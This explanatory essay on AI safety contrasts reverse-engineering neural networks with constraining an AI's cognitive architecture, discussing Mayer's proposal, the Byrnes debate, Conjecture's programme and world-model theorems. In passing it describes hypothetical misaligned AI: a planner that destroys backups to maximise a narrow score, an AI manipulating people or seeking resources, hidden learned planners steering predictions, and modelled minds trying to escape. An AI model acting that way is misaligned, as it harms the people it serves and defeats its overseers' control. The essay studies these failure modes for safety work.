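# Intervening on an AI system's cognitive architecture instead of reverse-engineering its network or the brain

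## What the two approaches describe and what each can change

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Developers set the weights indirectly, through a training procedure that adjusts them in small steps until the network does its task well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained this way, and their developers can read every weight without knowing how the network reaches its answers. Anyone who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour in such a system has to decide what to study first.

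Mechanistic interpretability research reverse-engineers the computations a particular trained network performs. An alternative starts from the system's cognitive architecture, which is the lasting organisation of its reasoning (which parts there are and how they form, update and use representations), as distinct from what the system has learned. Typical parts are a world model, which predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions, and a planner, which compares possible courses of action before the system acts. This structural description leaves out weights and neurons. Johannes Mayer's post *Constraining minds not goals* proposes to make powerful AI safe by limiting how such parts work, on the assumption that all general intelligences share them. Capping how many steps ahead a planner may look would be an architecture-level intervention, because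 it doesn't require decoding the system's knowledge.

### Marr's levels of analysis

Long before these networks existed, the computational neuroscientist David Marr (1982) held that a machine that processes information needs to be explained at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what the machine does and why. A cash register, for example, adds. Marr derived addition from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the items doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Only addition meets these conditions, and none of them involves a mechanism. The algorithmic level covers how the machine does it, using a representation (such as Arabic numerals) and a procedure (add the last digits, then carry). The implementation level is the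 physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors, and Marr mentions a tic-tac-toe player that two programmers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, and his own research gives an example. His first algorithm for how the brain combines the images from two eyes turned out to be wrong, and perception experiments favoured a second one, but the theory of what the brain was computing stayed the same. Structural descriptions of AI depend on the same loose coupling, because they are meant to stay true while the details underneath vary. The details still matter, as in the case of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Marr granted that part of the explanation must be a neural network with two stable states somewhere in the brain, but he thought few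 people would accept an account that left out the two three-dimensional readings.

Even the people who drew up the levels disagreed about how independent they are. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four "nearly independent" levels. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, wanted to restore attention to the connections between levels, and added learning and evolution at the top. He also remarked that one could argue that a description of the learning algorithms is deeper and more useful than a description of what they learn. That is close to the case for studying cognitive architecture, though Poggio was writing about brains.

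Researchers have since applied the levels to trained networks, but they disagree about which level reverse engineering belongs to. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place its main techniques at the implementation level, alongside recording from neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reply in effect that a network's implementation is just matrix multiplication, which we already fully understand, and that interpretability researchers are looking for the algorithm. The second view seems better because, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, until someone has interpreted what a network's internal values represent, the only "algorithm" anyone can name is the network's ordinary run from input to output. Both approaches are therefore ways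 to get an algorithmic description. Reverse engineering infers it from one network's internals, while the structural approach proposes it in advance.

### Three things called structure

The word "structure" is confusing here because it has three meanings. One is the network architecture, which is the number of layers, how they connect and what operation each performs. Designers settle it before training starts.

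Training then produces further structure inside that layout, as groups of units take on specialised roles that nobody assigned. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that people can anticipate how a system will behave in new situations only by understanding this learned structure. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

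The third meaning is cognitive architecture. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) defines it as the set of interconnected building blocks inside anything that perceives, processes what it perceives and acts, whether a person, a company or an AI. One of its diagrams shows a machine that lists all possible actions, scores each with a predictive model and performs the one with the highest score. Holtman then adds a block that removes illegal actions from the list before scoring. A designer can add this block without knowing how the predictive model arrives at its scores.

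The intervention is simple because Holtman specified a system with a separate list of actions. Training a network doesn't guarantee that it will have one. The network might weigh its options without storing them as a list, and then there would be no place to put the filter.

### What reverse engineering involves

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) consider a network understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. They divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses.

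A network is hard to divide into meaningful parts because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, the variables a network computes with. One might be "this text is in French". They usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of the network's activations, which are the values its units have while it runs. A circuit is a set of features or components whose connections together carry out one piece of a computation.

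A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained to reconstruct the larger network's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which can be active at a time. The reconstructions lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million candidate features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

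With a probe, the researcher instead starts with a concept and trains a simple classifier to detect it in the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Two kinds of experiment can show that the network uses it. In ablation, the researcher removes a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and sees what stops working. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a network completes one sentence about the capital of France and another about the capital of Italy. If copying a single activation from the France run into the Italy run changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carries information about the country.

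The justification for all this work is that networks do not have to solve problems the way people do, and any structural approach needs to answer it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might simply carry, but the network found a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and someone listing in advance the parts needed for addition would probably not have included Fourier transforms.

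Reverse engineering a brain has the same aim as reverse engineering an artificial network, but researchers have much poorer access to the brain. A connectome maps the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It does not show their activity, which neuroscientists record with methods ranging from electrodes next to single cells to scans of the whole brain. Marr urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from such data before knowing what the tissue has to compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can measure and alter every value in an artificial network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. Those researchers still do not understand the network as a whole, so better measurement alone is evidently not enough for such an understanding.

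A network can also be described without describing each unit separately. Neural dynamics is the study of how the units' joint activity changes over time. It suits recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at every step. The basic object is the fixed point, which *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) defines as a state h\* that the network's update F leaves unchanged when the input is zero, so that h\* = F(h\*). Researchers find these points numerically by minimizing the squared distance between F(h) and h over states h. They then use a linear approximation of the network near each point to tell whether nearby states return to it or move away.

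*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applied this method to networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative. It found something close to a line of fixed points, which can hold a running total, although the networks could in principle have done something very complicated. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes that the theorem behind the linear approximation does not cover borderline points, where a small deviation neither shrinks nor grows, although this has caused little trouble in practice.

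### One memory cell, described three ways

A single unit is enough to show how these descriptions differ. Let its state x change by the rule

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)),

where u is the input and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* used a single recurrent neuron in much this way, as a latch whose final output had to be near +0.8 for one class of sequence and near −0.8 for the other.

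With no input, the unit has stable states at about +0.957 and −0.957. If it starts at the upper one and receives an input of −1 for a single step, the state drops to 0.72, then climbs through 0.90 and 0.95 back to where it was. An input of −3 instead sends it to −0.80, and it then settles at the lower stable state.

The most detailed description is the rule itself, with its weight of 2. Anyone who has it can calculate the response to any input to any precision, and can intervene by changing the weight. At 0.5 the memory disappears, because the state decays to zero from any starting value. At 4 the unit stays in its upper state even through a pulse of −3. But one cannot tell from the number 2 alone that the unit has a memory. One has to work out what the rule does before knowing whether to raise or lower the weight, and nobody can do that by hand for billions of weights.

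Dynamically, the unit has two stable states, at about ±0.957, and a boundary between them at zero. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable. A small deviation from zero doubles at each step, while a small deviation from either stable state shrinks to about a sixth of its size. This description suggests intervening by pushing the state across zero. If the state is set to −0.1, it moves to the lower stable state on its own, and whoever sets it doesn't need to know the weight.

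The structural description is shorter still. The unit stores one bit, and the input writes to it. Blocking writes protects the bit. A gate that multiplies the input by zero does this, for example, whatever the weight is and wherever the stable states lie.

Explanatory reach is the range of systems and situations for which a description makes correct predictions. The rule with its weight is true only of this unit, but it covers every input. The description in terms of two stable states and their boundary holds for many units with different weights. There is similar evidence for larger networks, though only within a single task. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, reports that networks trained on the same task, such as storing bits, end up with widely differing weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. "One-bit store" applies most widely, to a transistor circuit as much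 as to a neuron, but it predicts the least about any one system. For example, it does not predict that a pulse of −1 leaves the bit alone and a pulse of −3 flips it.

A point of intervention is a place in a system where a change has a known, intended effect. Every weight in a network can be edited, but hardly any is a point of intervention, because hardly anyone knows what the edit would do. Knowledge of a change's effect can also go out of date. For example, adding a constant 0.2 to the unit's input moves the boundary from zero to about −0.20, so a push to −0.1, which used to flip the bit, no longer does.

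A description can apply to many models and tasks without identifying anything inside the system to change. Ku and colleagues recount an analysis, based only on the training task, which predicts that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where that shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. The prediction held for a range of models and tasks, but the only way it suggests to get a different result is to train the model on something else.

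The structural description of the memory cell shows where to intervene, but only because the input to a single unit is easy to see. In a large network, researchers first have to find the stored bit and the path that writes to it. They then have to show that changing the bit in the description has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network, a relation called causal abstraction. If they miss a second unit that also feeds into the cell, closing the gate on the known input won't stop the bit from changing.

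## The argument for constraining how a system reasons, and the objections

Johannes Mayer doesn't expect anyone to get a powerful AI's values exactly right, so he wants a system whose reasoning is limited tightly enough that flawed values can't lead to catastrophe. He would use it for a single task, which he describes on his Effective Altruism Forum profile as a "narrow pivotal act". In AI safety, a pivotal act is a task that would make the world much safer, for example by making it possible to stop others from building dangerous AI. In a related post, *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Mayer suggests uploading a human, or running a copy of a person's mind on a computer.

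He reports no experiment in his proposal to constrain minds, and he grants that he doesn't yet know which constraints would be sufficient. He argues that such constraints exist and that people can find them without decoding a network.

### From opaque knowledge to general constraints

A powerful system will have learned a large world model, and Mayer starts by conceding that most of its contents (what the system knows, the concepts it uses, and the details of its predictions) will probably stay too complicated for people to read. Reverse-engineering results so far, including the lossy reconstructions of GPT-4's activations, give little reason to disagree.

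Mayer then separates these contents from the algorithms that build the world model, update it and consult it during planning. The algorithms may be simple even though the contents aren't. His example, which he calls trivial, is a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves. A programmer who doesn't know why the program scores one position above another can still change the search so that it never considers sacrificing the queen.

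Even that rule is harder to write than it looks. Suppose an enemy knight attacks the king and the queen at once, and no piece can capture it. The king has to move, and the opponent then takes the queen. If the search drops every move that lets the opponent take the queen, the program has no moves left. The structure of the search doesn't determine what counts as a sacrifice, so the programmer must decide.

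The argument so far covers one program whose design someone knows. To extend it to all powerful AI, Mayer bets that general reasoning has only a few elegant designs. He compares it to writing an interpreter for the programming language LISP. Endlessly many programs could interpret LISP, but there are only a few clean ways to write one. He likewise expects every general intelligence to have something like concepts, a world model, and search or planning. A constraint stated in those terms would then apply to all of them, whether neural networks or hand-written programs.

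This bet combines a weaker claim with a stronger one. The weaker claim, that every general intelligence models the world and plans in some form, could be true, and a theorem about world models, discussed in the next section, bears on part of it. The stronger claim is that the planner is separate enough from everything else for someone to limit it. Constraints require this separation, just as Holtman's filter requires a separate list of actions.

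The LISP comparison doesn't support the stronger claim. People who write interpreters like clean code, but training only rewards a network for good answers, which it can produce with methods a programmer wouldn't choose. The network that did clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms is a small example. There may well be few elegant designs, but that doesn't mean training will find one of them.

How much this matters depends on who is building the system. Someone who designs an AI from scratch can give it a separate planner and ignore how other minds work. Mayer takes this approach in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, where he wants people to write the algorithms of intelligence themselves instead of letting stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, "grow" them. The algorithms would stay fixed and only the world model would change, which should make the system easier to reason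 about. He needs the claim about all intelligences only for his larger ambition, a single theory that covers today's networks, older symbolic programs and future AI. He accepts that this theory would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if it didn't apply to a system that forms concepts, models the world and plans.

### Limits on effects and limits on reasoning

Mayer gives several examples of possible limits. The system could use as few abstract concepts as possible, or consider only short plans with little impact. Its interventions could be limited in how much space they affect and in what they later cause. He also mentions capping how abstract a plan can become and how complicated the web of concepts can be.

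He contrasts these with a strategy based only on effects. One could predict the world after each plan, compare it with the world if the AI did nothing, and reject any plan that makes too much difference. This rule applies to any system, however it reasons. Mayer thinks safe limits of this kind exist but are hard to write down without knowing how the system represents the world and generates plans. He argues that the right limits become short and even obvious once one can talk about planners and concepts.

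The two strategies are compatible, and the distinction between them isn't always sharp. For example, a limited footprint, which is on Mayer's own list, limits effects, but it becomes part of the reasoning if the planner applies it while generating plans.

### A small planner

An invented example, far simpler than any real system, shows what these limits do. A program looks after a server that is running out of disk space. At each step it has ten options, including deleting the backups, copying them to a second disk, checking the copy, moving the backups to the temporary folder, and restarting the machine, which empties that folder. The program lists all 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10) three-step plans, uses a world model to predict how much space each would free, and carries out the best one.

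The programmer, worried about the backups, bans the option of deleting them. As Mayer says, this takes one line of code and no knowledge of the world model. It leaves 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 plans, but 25 of those move the backups to the temporary folder and restart the machine at a later step. In two of the 25, the program copies the backups in time. In the other 23, the backups are lost. Those 23 are only about 3% of the remaining plans, but the planner doesn't choose at random, and it will pick one of them if losing the backups frees the most space.

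Suppose the programmer lifts the ban and caps plans at two steps instead. That leaves 100 two-step plans and ten one-step plans. The cap rules out the sensible plan, which was to copy the backups, check the copy and then delete the originals. It still allows moving the backups and restarting, or copying the backups and deleting the originals without a check, because each takes only two steps.

The two-step cap on planning also doesn't limit how many actions the program can take. If it plans again after every step, it can carry out a long series of actions, just as a chess program that looks only two moves ahead can play a whole game.

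A limit on effects would work better here. If the programmer rejects every plan that leaves no copy of the backups, all 23 harmful plans are blocked and the sensible one is allowed. This limit works only if the world model's predictions are right and someone can express "no copy of the backups" in the world model's terms. Expressing it is easy on a server with named files, but Mayer expects the contents of a powerful system's world model to be mostly unreadable.

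Limiting the number of steps in a plan raises a similar problem. When Mayer wrote *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, he was working on how a program could discover useful high-level actions, such as "grab object", from how its environment changes. Such a program might learn a single action, "tidy up", that moves old files to the temporary folder and restarts the machine. The harmful plan would then be only one step long. So what a depth limit prevents depends on what the system has learned, even though the limit seems purely a matter of design.

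### Nobody knows the dangerous depth

Steven Byrnes, a researcher interested in how brain-like AI could be made safe, argued with Mayer at length in the comments under *Goal: Understand Intelligence*. Among other things, he disputed Mayer's proposal to limit search depth. Mayer had said that if a system is plain code with loops, one can make it less capable by reducing how many times its search repeats. Mayer preferred this to limiting the computing power of an opaque network, because someone who understands tree search can work out what a given depth implies.

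Byrnes called the depth limit "basically useless" for making AI safe. Nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans become available, and dangerous plans may be simpler than the intended ones, as they are on the server. He added that the same problem affects every other way of restricting how much a system computes. People will be able to make any kind of powerful AI less capable by giving it less time or information, even without a theory of intelligence.

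Mayer had already conceded that fewer repetitions wouldn't solve the whole problem. He is right that depth has a definite meaning in a tree search, while the amount of computing power in a network does not. But the known effect of changing the depth setting is on the search. The setting is therefore a point of intervention for making the search shallower, but not for preventing a particular harm until someone can show which depths rule that harm out.

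### Knowledge without labels

Byrnes also argued that Mayer faced a dilemma. If programmers have to write facts such as "tires are black" into the code, the project is hopelessly impractical. If a learning algorithm picks up such facts from unlabelled data, it will produce an enormous store of statements like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The AI's goals would have to refer to these entities, and nobody could tell what the entities stood for or how the goals would carry over to new situations.

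Mayer chose the learning algorithm. He said that even a store of that kind would be progress, since nobody understands the internal structures of today's networks. He thought general rules might also make the learned model easier to read, just as C code is easier to follow when programmers avoid "goto", which jumps to another place in the program. He didn't count the difficulty against his approach, because he thought any way of building an intelligence would face it. Byrnes replied that if every approach shares the problem, that is a reason to solve it before anyone builds such a system.

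Explicit rules may not be easier to read than a network. Byrnes pointed Mayer to John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, which rejects the common belief that they are. Wentworth's example is a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality. In it, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of them can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Anyone can follow the diagram because the person who drew it named its five nodes. If someone replaces the names with X1 to X5, a computer will do the same calculations, but the reader won't know what they are about. A learning algorithm that builds a diagram with a million nodes doesn't name them, so they are just as hard to interpret.

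A commenter on Wentworth's post says the comparison must be fair. Models based on logic or probability can solve the same problems as deep learning, but not if a person has to write the whole structure by hand. Another commenter agrees that a learned probabilistic model differs from a network mostly in degree, though the difference might still be large. The discussion also includes a complaint that Wentworth's title is too strong.

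Mayer thought the title plainly false. He said the network's Fourier method for clock arithmetic, translated into Python code, would be harder to understand than the obvious Python version. That is true, but Byrnes answered that the obvious version contains no learned values, and that no AI that does useful work in the real world will be like that. He thought it fairer to compare an image classifier with 100 million weights to one with 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. The Python is slightly less mysterious. Mayer replied that code is easier to prove things about and to simplify automatically. Byrnes doubted that either would help much, because the real world isn't part of any formal proof system and a program that recognises thousands of kinds of object can't be arbitrarily simple.

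Byrnes has the stronger argument about whether learned contents would be readable, but Mayer's proposal doesn't depend on their being readable. Mayer told Byrnes that an unreadable world model doesn't matter if one can change the code that generates it to guarantee certain properties. The difficulty is naming a property that would make the system safe, and Mayer acknowledged that understanding intelligence wouldn't directly provide one.

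### Leaving out the concept of manipulation

His most concrete suggestion is an algorithm that finds the smallest set of concepts needed for a task. For very many problems, an AI restricted to those concepts would be unable to think about manipulating people, even if its world model contained the knowledge to do so. The programmer would have to know how the system stores concepts, but not what each one means. The algorithm is the best example in the exchange of what a structural description might make possible.

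Byrnes objected that manipulating people is useful. An AI looking for the best way to improve a solar cell will find that it helps to get more resources for experiments, which belong to people. Very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, which researchers call instrumental convergence. An algorithm that keeps whatever the task needs might therefore keep the concept of a person.

Whether it does depends on what "needs" means. A design that improves on existing cells by some fixed amount might require only physics and chemistry. The best achievable design might also require money and laboratories, and therefore people. Mayer's algorithm would have to include a standard for when a result is good enough, and someone would have to set that standard low enough to leave people out but high enough for a pivotal act.

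Byrnes considered other ways to keep an AI from reasoning about people. Developers could remove people from the training data, which causes other problems and requires no theory of intelligence. They could try to find the concept of people in the finished world model, which is interpretability research again. Or they could put everything about people in a separate module, but the rest of the world model would probably learn about them too, because an algorithm that can learn that cars exist by looking at a street can learn that people exist the same way.

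Byrnes argued that the format of a world model has little to do with safety, and suggested a test that needs no new AI. Someone could assume that the world model is a Bayes net, a diagram of probabilities like the one with the sprinkler, and spend as long as they like looking for anything in that format that helps with alignment. He expected them to find "very little". For example, the difference between advising a person and manipulating them matters a great deal for safety, but no choice of data format explains it. Mayer answered that such brainstorming was quite different from what he did. He said that when he understands a mechanism, he notices useful interventions without trying, though he admitted that he had explained this badly. The test still seems fair for his proposal, because if structure is enough to reveal the right constraints, it should be possible to state one for a design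 that people already know in full.

### A system that works as designed

Mayer wanted the part of the system that builds the world model to contain no unlabelled values, so that anything people didn't understand would be in the model it builds. Byrnes replied that machine learning already works like this. People wrote and completely understand both the algorithm that trains a language model and the one that runs it, but that understanding hasn't made the models safe.

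The comparison with language models is not entirely fair to Mayer. Nobody writes a planner when they build a language model. If the model plans, its method is in the weights with everything else it has learned, and reading the training code won't reveal it. Mayer wants planning to be in the code that people write, which would give programmers a search to limit and a list of options to edit, as on the server.

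They would still have what Byrnes called the "very obvious failure mode", in which the world model, the planner and the part that scores outcomes all work correctly, and the AI carries out a plan to wipe out humanity. This happens because something in the world model has a high score that it shouldn't have, and the planner finds a way to get it. Byrnes regards this as the main unsolved problem. The same thing happens on the server, where the planner loses the backups because the score counts only free space.

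Mayer was more concerned that a very accurate world model might come to contain a mind. If the AI modelled a person or a dangerous adversary in enough detail, the copy might try to escape. He hoped that people who understood the modelling algorithm could prevent it from producing such models. Byrnes thought the risk was very low in this kind of system and easy to reduce further, and he wanted to set it aside until someone had solved the obvious problem. Byrnes had the last word in that part of the discussion, but Mayer's proposal to constrain minds does offer an answer, because it is meant to make a planner safe even if it has the wrong goals. The answer is incomplete without a set of constraints that rules out the harmful plans.

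### Planners that nobody designed

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised an earlier, less extreme version of Mayer's worry, that a planner could arise inside a learned part of a system. To predict a world with people in it, a world model may have to work out what they will decide, so training it to predict well might produce a process that compares courses of action. A limit on the official planner wouldn't affect this hidden process. If the hidden process also had a goal and shaped the predictions to suit it, the official planner would be choosing among plans that process had already scored.

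A limit on how many steps ahead a system searches can be less effective if the system has learned parts, even if none of them contains a planner. For example, a chess program can learn from the results of many games to score a position by who usually wins from there. If it always plays the move that leads to the best-scoring position, it searches only one move ahead, but the scores reflect how whole games turned out. Capping the search at one move therefore removes much less foresight than a programmer might expect.

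In a more hopeful comment on *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, one reader argued that if people could design a search that accepts any target, instead of growing one tied to a target nobody understands, they would have solved the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal they intended. (Experiments on games and puzzles address the separate question of whether people can give a new target to a search that a network has learned for itself.) Someone replying to the comment agreed that the design would be an advance. But it might rule out hidden planners and still leave people unable to predict how the AI would apply its goal in new situations, or whether the goal would stay the same as the AI kept learning.

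### What if the research succeeds?

Byrnes's remaining objection is to the research itself. Anyone who understood intelligence well enough to constrain it could probably also build it. He expected that the kind of system Mayer wanted would need far less computing power than a language model, probably by orders of magnitude, so a great many people could run one and governments would find it very hard to control. It would also learn from less data. That makes a sudden jump in capability more likely, and a long period with mediocre, roughly human-level AI less likely. Language models might also have safety advantages, because they rely on human concepts and can write out their reasoning in words, and these advantages would be lost. And if language models stop improving before they become dangerous, Mayer's project would have created a new danger.

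Byrnes granted that the work would be very useful for technical safety research, but he pointed out that the source code of a misaligned superintelligence would be useful too, and that publishing it would kill everyone.

Mayer agreed that wide access would be bad. He proposed keeping the code secret and, ideally, not running it before knowing how to steer it. He conceded to another commenter that working out alignment first might be safer, but he thought it would be slower and that there wasn't time, because developers don't coordinate. This is a judgement about the pace of other people's AI research, and analysing cognitive architecture can't confirm it.

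Thane Ruthenis, who also took part, questioned whether the safer route exists. He argued that a robust way to align an AI must account for how the AI will change as it learns, and that such an account already reveals a good deal about how general intelligence works. He thought a full solution would therefore be easy to turn into instructions for building a general intelligence. Mayer replied that parts of a solution might reveal much less. For example, a theory of how to make an AI accept being switched off would not explain how to build a world model of the game Minecraft. Ruthenis agreed. Constraints on a planner might be similarly safe to study, provided researchers can study them on existing systems.

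### Cognitive Emulation

The AI company Conjecture had announced a similar programme in February 2023. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) sets the goal of "predictably boundable systems" instead of a general AI with the right values. Conjecture considered this goal far simpler and a useful step towards full alignment. It objected to systems it called "Magical", which developers train end to end without understanding how they work. It too shared few technical details, because most other developers were racing to build AI that was as powerful and general as possible.

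The main difference from Mayer's proposal is that Conjecture wanted to imitate human reasoning, while Mayer is looking for features that every general intelligence has. According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, an unofficial summary, a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". This approach does not assume that all minds share a design, but it needs a good account of how people reason. Human reasoning is also not safe in itself, since people deceive each other and plan harm. The advantage of imitating it is that people have long experience of what other people can and can't do.

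Readers disagreed about whether it was sensible for a small company to attempt this. One commenter had valued Conjecture for research that others could build on, and thought the new programme was disconnected from all other safety work and would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another replied that nobody knows how to align AI, so a proposal that is really different and not obviously bad deserves credit.

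*An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, on Conjecture's website, presents the idea in a more practical form. The company proposes to train language models for specific, predictable tasks, to build AI out of components with as few language models as possible, and to automate real workflows with reliable "AI macros" before moving on to harder ones. Here the structure consists of the steps in a workflow. Developers can see what passes from one step to the next and can restrict it, as Holtman restricts the list of actions. Each language model has a smaller task, but developers still can't see how the model does it.

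## Mathematical results on what every capable agent must contain

Mayer's bet that general intelligences share a few designs includes the weaker claim that they all model their environment. This claim is precise enough to prove or refute, at least for simple environments, and people have tried to prove it since 1970.

### From the good regulator to selection theorems

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the proof establishes much less than the title claims. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed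 way instead of at random. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed response as a model, but it can be the same response to every state. Suppose one button brings a room to 20 degrees whatever its temperature was before. A device that always presses the button regulates the room perfectly and so counts as a model of it, but nobody could learn anything about the room from the device.

John Wentworth, whose post on interpretability Byrnes had recommended to Mayer, proposed a repair in 2021. His regulator observes the system, stores something, and only later learns which of many tasks it has to perform. If the tasks are varied enough, it could need anything relevant that its observations revealed about the system, so it must keep all of that in memory. Wentworth wanted more results of this kind, which he called selection theorems. They derive an agent's internal structure from the fact that training,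 evolution or some other process keeps only agents that do well. Mayer could use such a theorem because it would hold for both a neural network and a hand-written program.

### How an agent's choices reveal its environment

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved a result of this type for agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can reach every state from every other. The agent always sees which state it is in, and the history and the goal determine its choice. In this setting, a world model is a list of approximations to the probabilities P.

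Goals consist of sub-goals, such as taking a certain action now, reaching a certain state at the next step, or reaching it eventually. A goal can require a series of sub-goals in order, and it can allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine in a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal of depth n or less with at least 90% of the best achievable probability. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training.

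In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a certain action produces a certain outcome with probability 0.2, and the agent will get ten attempts. It can press a green button and then try to get the outcome at most k times, or press a red button and then try to get it more than k times. It can't influence the outcomes, so it can only pick the likelier goal. At k = 1, "more than once" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent should press red. At k = 2, "at most twice" has a probability of 0.68, so it should press green. An observer who raises k from zero will see the agent switch to green at k = 2, and dividing 2 by the ten attempts gives the outcome's probability, 0.2.

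An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, but only if the two alternatives are nearly as good as each other. In this example it would need a failure rate of about 0.4 to switch one step early. More attempts make the estimate finer, and each attempt adds two sub-goals, so an agent that handles longer goals gives away more. Richens and colleagues show that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

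For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.60 at n = 2, which would allow any estimate from 0 to 0.8. (This case is hypothetical, because even one attempt takes three sub-goals.) The limit falls to 0.084 at n = 51, or 25 attempts, and to 0.027 at n = 501, or 250 attempts. Even a very unreliable agent reveals a lot if its goals are long enough. For example, with a failure rate of 0.9, the limit at n = 501 is 0.08.

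The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 501, the error can be as large as 0.0021, about twice the probability. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited goals may need to learn only the more common transitions. This matters for safety measures that rely on the agent's predictions, because the accidents they are meant to prevent may be rare.

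### The experiment, and agents that don't look ahead

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and then reconstructed the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average error was 0.171 for the least trained agents with the shortest goals and 0.031 for the most trained agents with the longest goals. For the most trained agents, the error fell from 0.066 at the shortest goal setting, 10, to 0.034 at 50, and changed little with longer goals.

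Every agent failed completely at some of its goals, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The reconstruction still worked, which is encouraging for less orderly agents. But these agents already had an explicit world model, which they learned from the random steps and used to decide what to do. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover such a model from outside, but not that an agent built without one would develop one.

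A second theorem in the same work concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything definite about any transition probability, because it needs to know which action is best for each set of target states, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If all actions in an environment have the same effect, for example, every choice is optimal whatever the probability of a given outcome, so an observer who sees only the choices can't narrow that probability down. An agent of this kind may still have a world model, but its success isn't evidence of one. This makes training for short horizons, the subject of a later section, interesting to people who want to limit how far a system plans.

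The variety of goals matters as much as their length, because a policy, the rule by which an agent picks actions, can be perfect for one task and reveal very little about the environment. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, which explains a related paper, considers what an observer who knows nothing about an environment can learn from the policy of an agent that is perfect at collecting one fixed reward there. The policy specifies the right action in each state, so it gives the observer log₂ of the number of actions, in bits, for each state. In an environment the size of the one Richens and colleagues used, with 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. A full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, each a real number.

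### Agents that gamble, see badly or fail at some goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state. Random choices are harder to interpret. An agent that tosses a coin between the red and green buttons, and then does as well as possible, achieves at least half the best possible probability of success, but its choice reveals nothing, so Cifuentes has to assume a failure rate below one half. The guarantees are also looser. For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.16 after 25 attempts and 0.038 after 250, compared with 0.084 and 0.027 for agents that don't randomise.

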